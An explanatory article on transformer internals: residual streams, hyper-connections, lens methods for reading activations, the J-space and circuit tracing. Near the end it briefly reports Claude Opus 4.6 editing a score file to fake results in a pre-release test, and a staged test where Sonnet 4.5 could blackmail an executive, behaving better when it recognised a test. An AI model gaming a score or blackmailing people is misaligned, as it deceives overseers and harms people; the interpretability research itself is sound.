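In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) deleted one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining, and tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Deleting early layers greatly lowered the score. Many later layers, particularly those after the 18th, could be removed with little or no loss, and some deletions raised the score.

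They also measured the angle between stream vectors at different depths:

distance = arccos(cosine of the two vectors) / π

In Qwen3 8B, nearly half of the layers had a distance below 0.2 from the previous layer. Those layers may still add a lot, because a distance of 0.2 is an angle of 36°, and turning a vector that far requires adding a perpendicular vector 73% as long. LLaMA2 13B provides clearer evidence that later layers add less, because its distances approached zero over the last third of the network.

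Sun and colleagues blame Pre-Norm for later layers adding less. They trained two 130-million-parameter LLaMA-style models that differed only in where they normalised. In the Pre-Norm model, most layers after the first could be deleted with negligible loss of performance. In the Post-Norm model, the early layers were expendable and the late ones mattered. This is good evidence that the placement of normalisation determines which layers are expendable, though Post-Norm doesn't eliminate expendable layers.

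Sun and colleagues' theory is less conclusive. They say the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth, but their proof only shows that the growth is between linear and exponential. If variance grows linearly, length grows as the square root of depth, which is what Everett found in models before training.

One proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer k by 1/√k. This is meant to keep the residual stream vector short throughout the model, so that each layer's addition changes it proportionally more. Models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters reached a lower loss with it. However, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the method did not increase the use of late layers on any of three measures, and appeared to concentrate computation in earlier layers. Starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training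 did increase the use of late layers. LayerNorm Scaling may well lower the loss, but perhaps not by making late layers contribute more.

### What the late layers do

Deleting a layer can leave a model's score on a multiple-choice exam unchanged even though the layer was doing something, because the score depends only on how the model ranks a few answers. A layer may adjust thousands of probabilities without changing that ranking.

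Csordás and colleagues looked for such effects in Llama 3.1 70B. They ran grade-school maths problems through the model, skipped one layer, and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed those contributions a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. So the late layers matter to the prediction, but they apparently don't build much on one another.

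A variant of this experiment skips the layer only for tokens up to a certain point and measures the effect on predictions for later tokens. Apart from a few layers at the very top, skipping layers in the second half had barely any effect. If later tokens were using intermediate results from those layers through attention, skipping the layers would have changed the predictions more. The late layers therefore seem mostly to refine the prediction at the current token.

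Csordás and colleagues found no sign that transformers use more layers for harder problems, although one would expect them to, since a transformer can only use the result of one step in a later layer. The average depth of the influential layers was the same for easy and hard maths problems, and for questions with few and many reasoning steps. When they learned linear maps between the layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and those of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B, each layer matched best with the one at the same relative depth. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps.

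The samples were small, with ten problems in most experiments and 20 per difficulty level. There is also evidence that depth is worth having:

- Among 132 open base models, deeper ones performed better, even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for other aspects of scale.
- Gromov and colleagues could remove half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, but not on maths. Other studies of layer removal found the same exception.
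- Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when the training loss covered only the answers and not the questions.

The last result suggests that the fixed depth of large models isn't inherent to transformers. Predicting the next word of an arbitrary question is mostly guesswork, and matching the probabilities of the possible words may take up layers that could otherwise be used to compute the answer.

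If late layers work independently of each other, the stream has to hold all their inputs at once. Csordás and colleagues point out that the stream's width could then be a bottleneck.

### Several streams instead of one

Hyper-connections widen the stream without widening the blocks. In *Hyper-Connections* (2024), each token starts with n copies of its embedding, stacked as the rows of an n × d matrix X. Every block then updates the matrix as follows:

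Xₖ₊₁ = B Xₖ + c F(a Xₖ)

- The n reading weights in a combine the streams into one vector of width d, which the block normalises and processes as usual.
- The n writing weights in c determine how much of the block's output each stream receives.
- The n × n mixing matrix B exchanges content between the streams.

After the last layer, the model adds the streams together. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary Pre-Norm.

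Suppose two streams of width 1 hold 4 and 2. Reading weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the block an input of 3. Suppose the block outputs 1. If B has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), mixing turns the streams into 3.5 and 2.5. Writing weights of 1 and 0 then add the block's output to the first stream only, giving 4.5 and 2.5.

In most recent versions, a small matrix computes all these weights from the streams, separately for each token. With four streams of width 4,096, it maps 16,384 numbers to 4 + 4 + 16 = 24 weights and has 393,216 parameters, about 1% as many as the attention block in Ministral 3 8B. The four streams store four times as many numbers per token as a single stream, but the attention and feed-forward matrices stay the same size.

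#### Keeping the mixing stable

A plain skip connection multiplies the old vector by 1 at every block. Hyper-connections multiply it by a different matrix each time, and the product of many matrices can explode or vanish. If every mixing matrix stretched the same combination of streams by 10%, that combination would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 blocks. With 10% shrinkage at each block instead, less than 0.003% of it would remain.

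Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevent this by making B doubly stochastic. Its entries are never negative, and every row and column sums to one. Each condition has a simple consequence:

- Because the rows sum to one, each new stream is a weighted average of the old streams, so no coordinate can exceed the largest value it had in any of them.
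- Because the columns sum to one, mixing preserves the total of the streams, so their shared content can't vanish.

The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both guarantees hold over any number of blocks. But differences between streams can still shrink. In the example, mixing preserves the total of 6 but halves the difference from 2 to 1. Ten blocks with the same mixing matrix would reduce the difference to about a thousandth of its original size, unless the writing weights kept restoring it.

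To obtain such a matrix, the model computes n² unrestricted numbers, makes them positive with the exponential function, and then alternates between dividing each row by its sum and dividing each column by its sum. For example, if the positive matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), one round gives rows (0.60, 0.33) and (0.40, 0.67). The columns now sum to one and the rows to 0.93 and 1.07. Further rounds bring the row sums closer to one, but *TBP-mHC* (2026) points out that a finite number of rounds doesn't guarantee an exactly doubly stochastic matrix.

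The constraint covers only the mixing, so blocks can still add values that are too large to the residual stream. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a 314-billion-parameter model from Motif Technologies, describes this problem. The original mHC lets each writing weight range from 0 to 2. At Motif 3's scale, weights above 1 repeatedly amplified the blocks' outputs, and extremely large values built up across the layers. The developers gradually lowered the maximum from 2 to 1 during training.

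#### More than four streams

Most models with hyper-connections have four streams. *xHC* (2026) tested more streams in a 2.5-billion-parameter model. Going from four to 16 streams with mHC lowered the loss by only 0.006 and raised training computation by 32%.

Adding streams quickly increases the computation because the matrix that produces the weights grows roughly with the cube of the number of streams. With 16 streams of width 4,096, this matrix would have 18.9 million parameters, 48 times as many as with four streams. The benefit is small because every stream receives a multiple of the same output vector, so additional streams have little distinct information to store.

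The xHC design keeps 16 streams, and each block reads all of them but updates only four. To give the streams more varied material, it also combines a token's feed-forward output with the outputs of the tokens just before it. In the same 2.5-billion-parameter model, going from four to 16 streams this way lowered the loss by 0.012 and used 4% more computation. Because the feed-forward step no longer treats each token separately, it is harder to say which part of a layer moves information between tokens.

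### Letting a layer choose among earlier outputs

Attention Residuals drop the running sum. Each block instead receives a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier blocks' outputs for the same token. With v₀ for the embedding and vᵢ for the output of block i, the input to block k is

αₖ₀v₀ + αₖ₁v₁ + … + αₖ,ₖ₋₁vₖ₋₁

An ordinary transformer gives every term a weight of 1. Here the weights come from a softmax over the scores

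wₖ · RMSNorm(vᵢ)

where wₖ is a trained vector that belongs to block k and is the same for every token. The weights still vary between tokens because the outputs do. They sum to one, so the input doesn't grow with depth, and an early output can have as much weight at block 60 as at block 6. Normalising the outputs before scoring them keeps a long vector from winning through its length alone.

The model needs more memory because it has to keep all the earlier outputs instead of one sum. A model with Ministral's 68 blocks would need to keep up to 68 vectors per token. Block Attention Residuals reduce this by grouping the blocks and storing one sum per group. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses groups of eight blocks, or four transformer layers. With groups of that size, the last of 68 blocks would draw on only ten vectors: the embedding, eight completed sums and the unfinished sum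 of the current group.

### Gains, costs and use in released models

*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *xHC* compared these designs in mixture-of-experts models with 18 billion parameters. MSAR, Qin and colleagues' own design, applies Attention Residuals to four versions of each output, three of which include material from preceding tokens.

| Design | Final training loss | Perplexity compared with one stream |
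|---|---|---|
| One stream | 1.799 | |
| Four streams with constrained mixing (mHC) | 1.776 | 2.3% lower |
| Attention Residuals | 1.769 | 3.0% lower |
| 16 streams, four updated at a time (xHC) | 1.758 | 4.0% lower |
| Multi-Stream Attention Residuals (MSAR) | 1.750 | 4.8% lower |

According to Qin and colleagues, the ordinary design needs 1.30 times as much training computation as mHC to reach the same loss, 1.35 times as much as Attention Residuals and 1.58 times as much as MSAR. *xHC* reports an average of 44.8 for mHC and 48.8 for its own design on a set of practical tests. Each paper found its own design to be the best. The two papers come from overlapping groups of researchers and give identical losses for their shared baselines, so they don't independently confirm each other.

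Extra streams also add more work than counts of arithmetic show, because the hardware has to move the streams in and out of memory at every block. *xHC* estimates that mHC with four streams moves 34 numbers per block for each coordinate of the model width. The full version of xHC moves 73.5, and a faster variant moves 40.

Several large models already use these designs. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that the model series uses mHC, and *Motif 3* describes the modified version with four streams. Qin and colleagues report that Kimi K3, which has more than a trillion parameters, was trained with Attention Residuals. These models differ from their predecessors in many other ways, so we can't tell from their performance how much the new residual connections contribute.

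### What do separate streams carry?

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters and four streams to test whether the streams hold different information or are similar copies. They set two streams to zero at some layer, measured how much the model's predictions changed, then restored one of the two and measured again. A recovery of 100% would mean that the stream still missing made no difference.

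| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

Restoring either stream in a pair always undid more than half of the damage, so the streams overlap heavily. But they aren't interchangeable, because stream 1 was the less useful one in every pair that included it. Streams 1 and 3 had similar representations in many layers, yet restoring stream 3 recovered 16 percentage points more than restoring stream 1.

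The equations give reason to expect overlap, since all streams begin as copies of the embedding and every block writes multiples of a single vector to them. But the result comes from one small, weak model, which passed the test for knowing the answer on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. Peng and colleagues also kept the reading, writing and mixing weights fixed at their original values, whereas a model running normally would recompute them and might partly compensate for a missing stream.

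Streams can specialise when training assigns them to different tasks. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, added streams to a text-search model that had to match documents both by exact words and by meaning. The streams stayed highly similar throughout the network when both tasks used all of them. Giving each task its own streams made them diverge in the last few layers and raised the larger four-stream model's average search score from 0.457 to 0.475. This improvement remained without any mixing between streams, so it came from the weights that read from and write to them.

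#### Methods that assume a single stream

Peng and colleagues note that most interpretability methods implicitly assume a single residual stream. These methods include splitting the logits into one contribution per block, multiplying out virtual weights, applying the unembedding to intermediate vectors, and restoring a stream vector in causal tracing. Some methods have to change more than others.

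The logits can still be split in an mHC model that ends by adding its streams together. Mixing preserves the streams' total, so the final vector is the embedding multiplied by n, plus each block's output multiplied by the sum of its writing weights. A virtual weight between two blocks also still exists, but it is multiplied by a factor for how much of the earlier block's output reaches the later block through the streams. This factor changes from token to token, so the weights alone no longer determine the strength of the connection. In causal tracing, researchers must choose which stream to restore, and because the streams overlap, restoring one may hide the importance of another.

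Full Attention Residuals depart further from the standard residual stream, because there is no running sum to inspect at a given depth. Later blocks draw on the stored outputs of earlier blocks, so a change to one block's input reaches them only through that block's output.

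## What can be read directly from the residual stream?

In a model with a single residual stream, a program can save any token's vector after any layer. In Ministral 3 8B, this vector is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the architecture doesn't assign a meaning to any individual number. The methods below therefore translate the whole vector into words from the model's vocabulary.

### Rotating the stream

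One line of algebra shows why Mistral AI could rotate its model's stream without changing the predictions. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I, and suppose we rotate every vector x in the stream to Rx. To compensate, we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left, and every matrix W that reads from it by Rᵀ on the right. A block then receives

(W Rᵀ)(R x) = W (RᵀR) x = W x

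which is exactly what it received before. If it used to add the vector y, it now adds Ry, and the new sum Rx + Ry is the old sum, rotated. The unembedding also reads from the stream, so its Rᵀ cancels the rotation and every logit stays the same.

In two dimensions, a rotation by 45° turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). A property stored in the first coordinate alone is now spread evenly over both, but the model's predictions are identical. The first coordinate can therefore mean different things in two models that behave the same way.

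Normalisation limits this freedom a little. Without it, R could be any invertible matrix, as long as its inverse was built into the reading matrices. RMSNorm divides each vector by a number that depends on the vector's length, so R has to preserve lengths, which leaves only rotations and reflections. RMSNorm's trained weights γ each scale one coordinate, so we also have to merge them into the reading matrices before rotating. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). If we build that subtraction into the embedding and the writing matrices instead, LayerNorm does the same as RMSNorm.

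Trained models nevertheless treat some coordinates differently. Massive activations, for example, are concentrated in a few coordinates, and a random rotation would spread them over thousands. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this difference to Adam, the algorithm most developers use to adjust weights during training. The paper's experiments ruled out two other possible causes, layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

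Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's own gradient, so the direction of its step depends on the choice of coordinates. The first step moves every parameter by the same amount, so for a gradient of (3, 1) it lies along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45°, take Adam's first step and rotate back, the step lies along (1, 0). Plain gradient descent would move along (3, 1) in both cases.

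A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the unusual coordinates in a model with 12 million parameters trained on short stories. They disappeared when the model was trained with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. This is good evidence that Adam causes them in a very small model. But a coordinate with unusually large values doesn't necessarily represent any property of the text, so these findings don't make single coordinates readable.

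### How much can a vector hold?

Ministral's vocabulary has 131,072 entries, or 2¹⁷, so the choice of one token conveys at most 17 bits. It usually conveys less because text is predictable. Liao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 13.37 for their conventional 8-billion-parameter model, which corresponds to an average of log₂ 13.37, or about 3.7 bits per token. A stream vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, about 3,855 times the maximum for a token.

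The larger figure measures storage capacity. The model computes the vector from the text so far, so the vector can't contain more information about the text than the text does. A prompt of 100 tokens contains at most 1,700 bits of information, however many numbers the model uses to represent it. Later layers also don't respond to every difference between two vectors. The last bits of each number mostly reflect rounding, and features in superposition need spare capacity to limit interference.

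A vector can easily hold several intermediate results that the next token doesn't reveal. Latent computation is computation whose intermediate results exist only in the model's vectors and never appear in its text. It can extend over several tokens, because what layer 20 computes at one token is available to attention heads from layer 21 upwards at every later token. Only a written token can carry a result back to layer 1. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes this return through text as a significant bandwidth constraint.

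Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This lets them solve problems that need more successive steps than they have layers, so they tend to write down intermediate results when a problem is hard. They can leave out results that they compute within a single pass through the layers, so the written reasoning may be incomplete or describe a different method from the one the model used.

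### Three ways of turning a vector into words

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a vector h from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Reading the residual stream at each step shows how the prediction develops. In the toy model with the words "cat" and "dog", which has no normalisation, the embedding (1, 0, 2) gives logits of 3 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", so "cat" has a probability of 95%. After the attention block, the vector is (1, 2, 1) and both logits are 2, so each word has a probability of 50%. The final vector gives "cat" a probability of 88%.

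The logit lens works if a concept has roughly the same direction halfway through the model as at the end. Skip connections make this more likely but don't guarantee it, and the method often fails in early layers. On one prompt, Gurnee and colleagues could use it to follow the model's steps in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

The tuned lens first corrects the vector with a matrix A and a constant vector b, which researchers train separately for each layer:

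tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Training adjusts A and b until the lens's probabilities match the model's final output probabilities. The lens can use anything in the vector that correlates with the final answer, even if the model hasn't computed that answer yet. This makes the tuned lens the best of the three at predicting the output from any depth, but it tends to miss intermediate steps. For a prompt with the answer "red", it showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". In the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, A was nearly the identity matrix, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input.

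The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, replaces the later layers with their average effect. If h is the vector of token t after layer ℓ, a tiny change to it alters the final vectors of that token and all later ones, and a Jacobian records by how much. The researchers average this Jacobian over tokens, later positions and 1,000 stretches of text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

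Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Suppose a model represents a concept as (1, 0) in a middle layer, but the unembedding vector for its word is (0, 1). The logit lens gives the word a score of 0. In half of all contexts, the later layers add twice the first coordinate to the second, and in the other half they leave the vector unchanged. The Jacobian of these layers, averaged over contexts, has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). It maps (1, 0) to (1, 1), which gives the word a score of 1. This score reflects what the concept tends to make the model write across many contexts, so the word may not appear in a particular one.

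| Lens | Correction before unembedding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | None | Often unreadable in early layers |
| Tuned | Trained to predict the model's output | Reports the answer instead of the steps towards it |
| Jacobian | Average effect on current and later outputs | Limited to single-token concepts, and noisy in the first third of the layers |

On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens identified that step more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets, including the questions that require two facts. The tuned lens did worst, but this test was bound to be hard for it because the correct word was never the one the model predicted.

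The Jacobian lens has other limits. A concept like "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a reader has to realise they belong together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues also found some lists they couldn't make sense of.

### Swapping one unspoken word for another

In every layer, each vocabulary entry has a direction, and moving the residual stream along that direction raises the entry's Jacobian lens score. There are more of these directions than dimensions, so together they can describe any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the vectors that combine only a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of a stream vector is the nearest vector in the J-space.

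To test whether the model uses these directions, researchers swap a vector's components along two of them and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. If the two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the vector (5, 1, 2) becomes (1, 5, 2).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first asked to think of an item from a category and then name it. Just before one answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model named soccer. When the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" were swapped, it named rugby. This result is partly built into the method, since the lens finds directions by their effect on words. A better test is whether changing other information about the same concept would change the answer equally well.

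For this, they recorded the model's vector for each concept on the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into its J-space part and the remainder, then scaled both to the same length before swapping them. The J-space part contained only 6 to 7% of the variance but affected what the model named far more than the remainder did.

The lens can also show intermediate steps that a model doesn't write out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps made the expected new answer the most probable in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for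 the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues also represented the silent step without the lens, by averaging vectors from different prompts that imply the same concept. They then split this average into the same two parts.

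| What they swapped | New item among the five most probable answers | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the two-step test, the J-space part accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance. Changing the remainder had some effect, but most of it disappeared when the researchers stopped later layers from writing the new concept into the J-space.

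In longer calculations, the results of the steps appear in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 became the lens's top-ranked output in Opus 4.5 at about 71% of the model's depth, followed by 42 about eight percentage points later and 49 only in the last layers.

Several later computations can also use the same direction. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match China. In a larger test with 16 kinds of question, the expected answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in directions that don't match their tokens.

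### How much of the stream is readable in this way?

The J-space part explains at most 10% of the variance of Sonnet 4.5's stream vectors, after subtracting what random directions would explain. About 25 of its directions are active at a time, between roughly 38% and 92% of the model's depth. With a vocabulary the size of Ministral's, specifying which 25 words are active takes about 341 bits, not counting their strengths. That is 20 times the most information one written token can carry, but only 0.5% of the storage in a vector of 4,096 numbers.

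The 25 words represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because many of them are related. When the model read lists of unrelated words, about six of the words it had read were present somewhere in this range of layers, and only one or two in any single layer. After it read a few animal names, nearly the whole category was present, including animals that hadn't appeared yet.

Directions that account for little of the variance can still have a large effect. The next feed-forward block amplified Jacobian lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, but it amplified the output vectors of the previous layer's hidden units only about as much as random directions. Certain attention heads also copy J-space content between tokens. When researchers switched off the 1% of heads most suited to this copying, the model's success rate at naming a concept they had inserted earlier in the text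 fell from 54% to 9%, but its most probable next token changed at only 5% of positions.

### What the model does without it

Sonnet 4.5 can use the same fact with or without the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave it eight passages in different languages and swapped the language's name in the J-space, for example from Spanish to French. The model then identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and detected an inserted French sentence.

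A test with line lengths gave a similar result. Models track how many characters a line contains so they can break the next line at the right place. During this task, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the count, numbers appeared in the lens and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

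A broader experiment removed the ten strongest Jacobian lens directions at every token, over a range of layers. To avoid simply deleting the answer, the researchers spared any word among the ten most probable next tokens. They then ran 14 tasks:

- Scores on multiple-choice exams, sentiment, grammatical acceptability, finding the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage barely changed.
- Accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero with the strongest version.
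- Summaries, translations, sonnets, analogies and answers to trivia questions fell below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, counts the recall of simple facts as automatic, but the trivia result doesn't fit this well. Another possible distinction is that the tasks that survived mostly provide the answer in the prompt or offer a few fixed choices, while the ones that suffered require the model to produce the answer.

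On school maths problems, the same removal did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Presumably the written steps held intermediate results that would otherwise have had to stay in the J-space.

The lens can also show content that doesn't appear in the model's text. During a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, and instead edited the file that contained the score. As the model wrote the false values, the lens showed the word "manipulation". Such a word is a clue to what the model is computing, but an investigator would still have to confirm it by other means.

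### Outside replication and criticism

Anthropic shared the work with several outside experts before publication and released their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the experts, Neel Nanda, leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 passages of text.

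| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Separate bands of layers | Similar, but less distinct |
| Steps in another language; spelling errors | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step |
| Rhymes planned in advance; arithmetic | Not replicated |

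Nanda considers the core claims replicated. He suspects his two-step questions were too easy, because pairs like France and Paris may have related directions, so swapping one partly swaps the other. He also thinks the weaker model or mistakes in the setup could explain the failures with rhymes and arithmetic. Those explanations are plausible, but the replication gives the least support to silent steps, which are the most interesting part of the original finding.

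On ambiguous sentences such as puns and lines of verse, Qwen's lens did show something new, namely Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean". Pushing the residual stream away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The result is preliminary, and the intervention may simply have disrupted the model.

Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them. He is cautious, for instance, about a staged test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the prompt, and removing the directions for such words raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. But the removal also stopped the model from writing that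 it was being tested, which it had done in 71% of runs. Nanda thinks part of the effect may come from the missing words, because what a model has written affects what it does next.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, question how unified the J-space is. They accept that some representations are available for both reports and reasoning, but think these might be a loose collection that different mechanisms produce and use. The lens selects directions that can have large effects, which alone could explain why so many components respond to them. Gurnee and colleagues haven't yet worked out how content enters the J-space.

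### Readable content and consciousness

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of the human brain. In this theory, many specialised processes work unconsciously in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that makes it available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They see parallels with the theory in the J-space's limited capacity, wide availability and separation from routine processing.

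They also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of a perception into consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues then ran a test in which they mixed the embeddings of two countries, e_A and e_B, in a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit":

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

In the early layers, the vector moved gradually from one country to the other as α increased. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country and switched abruptly to the other at a threshold. Dehaene and Naccache welcomed this result but listed remaining differences: a transformer has no activity that sustains itself in loops, no body, and no lasting memory of its conversations.

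Whether such a system is conscious depends on what "conscious" means. Dehaene and Naccache think consciousness is this kind of availability combined with self-monitoring, and that a machine could have both. Butlin and colleagues distinguish availability from subjective experience. They consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from this kind of research, but remain highly uncertain whether the models experience anything. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience.

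Removing J-space directions while the model described its own experience made its language flatter and more mechanical. The same happened when it described the feelings of an imagined person, so the J-space seems to support writing about experience in general. The swaps and removals are evidence about which information a model can use and report, whether or not it has experiences.

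## Can the wide layer be rewritten in units that people understand?

The Jacobian lens can show that a vector contains "spider", but not which hidden units put it there or how. Tracing a computation requires parts that each do one recognisable job, but many hidden units are polysemantic. Many researchers therefore replace the model's own units with a much larger set of artificial ones, with only a few active for any token. If superposition packs many features into few dimensions, a large enough set could give each feature its own coordinate.

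### A longer, mostly empty vector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on vectors saved from a finished model. Its encoder turns a vector x of d numbers into n feature activations f, where n is usually many times d. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from those activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Training adjusts both matrices and the constant vectors b and c to minimise

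loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets how much the error can increase in exchange for keeping a feature off. Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i. Each column has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns.

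For example, a two-dimensional stream might have three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and an autoencoder whose encoder rows are the same three vectors and whose constants are both zero. For x = (2, 0), the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns them into (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0). If the first two features are both present at strength 1, x is (0.5, 0.87). The activations are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the rebuilt vector is half as long as the original. The right features are active, but their strengths are underestimated because their directions interfere.

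The penalty adds to this. For a single feature of strength s, the loss at activation a is (s − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 2 gets an activation of 1.9. Newer designs avoid some of this shrinkage by keeping only the largest activations, or by using JumpReLU, which sets activations below a trained threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

### Imitating a computation

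An SAE describes a vector at one point in the model. With SAEs before and after a feed-forward block, we would know which features enter and leave it, but not how the block computes one set from the other.

A transcoder instead takes the block's input h and learns to predict its output:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

FF(h) ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

A transcoder is trained with the same form of loss as before, but with FF(h) as the target. So it is also a feed-forward block, with more hidden units than the original but far fewer of them active. Virtual weights can link its features directly to those of other layers.

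Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer's feed-forward block and every later one. If aₖ holds the feature activations at layer k, the imitation of block ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ

where Dₖ,ℓ is the decoder from layer k's features to block ℓ. A model with 17 feed-forward blocks needs 17 encoders and 153 decoders. The sparsity penalty applies the function tanh, which levels off at 1, to each activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vectors. A strong feature therefore costs hardly more than a moderate one, and the penalty comes close to counting the active features.

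The extra decoders shorten explanations because models often strengthen the same information over many layers. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, and the CLT replaced this chain with features in layer 1. In graphs for an analogy about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

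### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which the nodes are mostly active features and the arrows are their direct effects on each other. An arrow's size is the first feature's activation times the weight connecting it to the second. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. All such contributions add up to the second feature's input before its threshold is applied.

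This addition works only if everything between two features is linear, so the team held the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their values on that prompt.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Haiku had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. On the first path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for that pair of digits, which promoted answers ending in 5. On the second, features for the rough size of the two numbers led to a feature for sums of around 92. Together, the two paths favoured 95.

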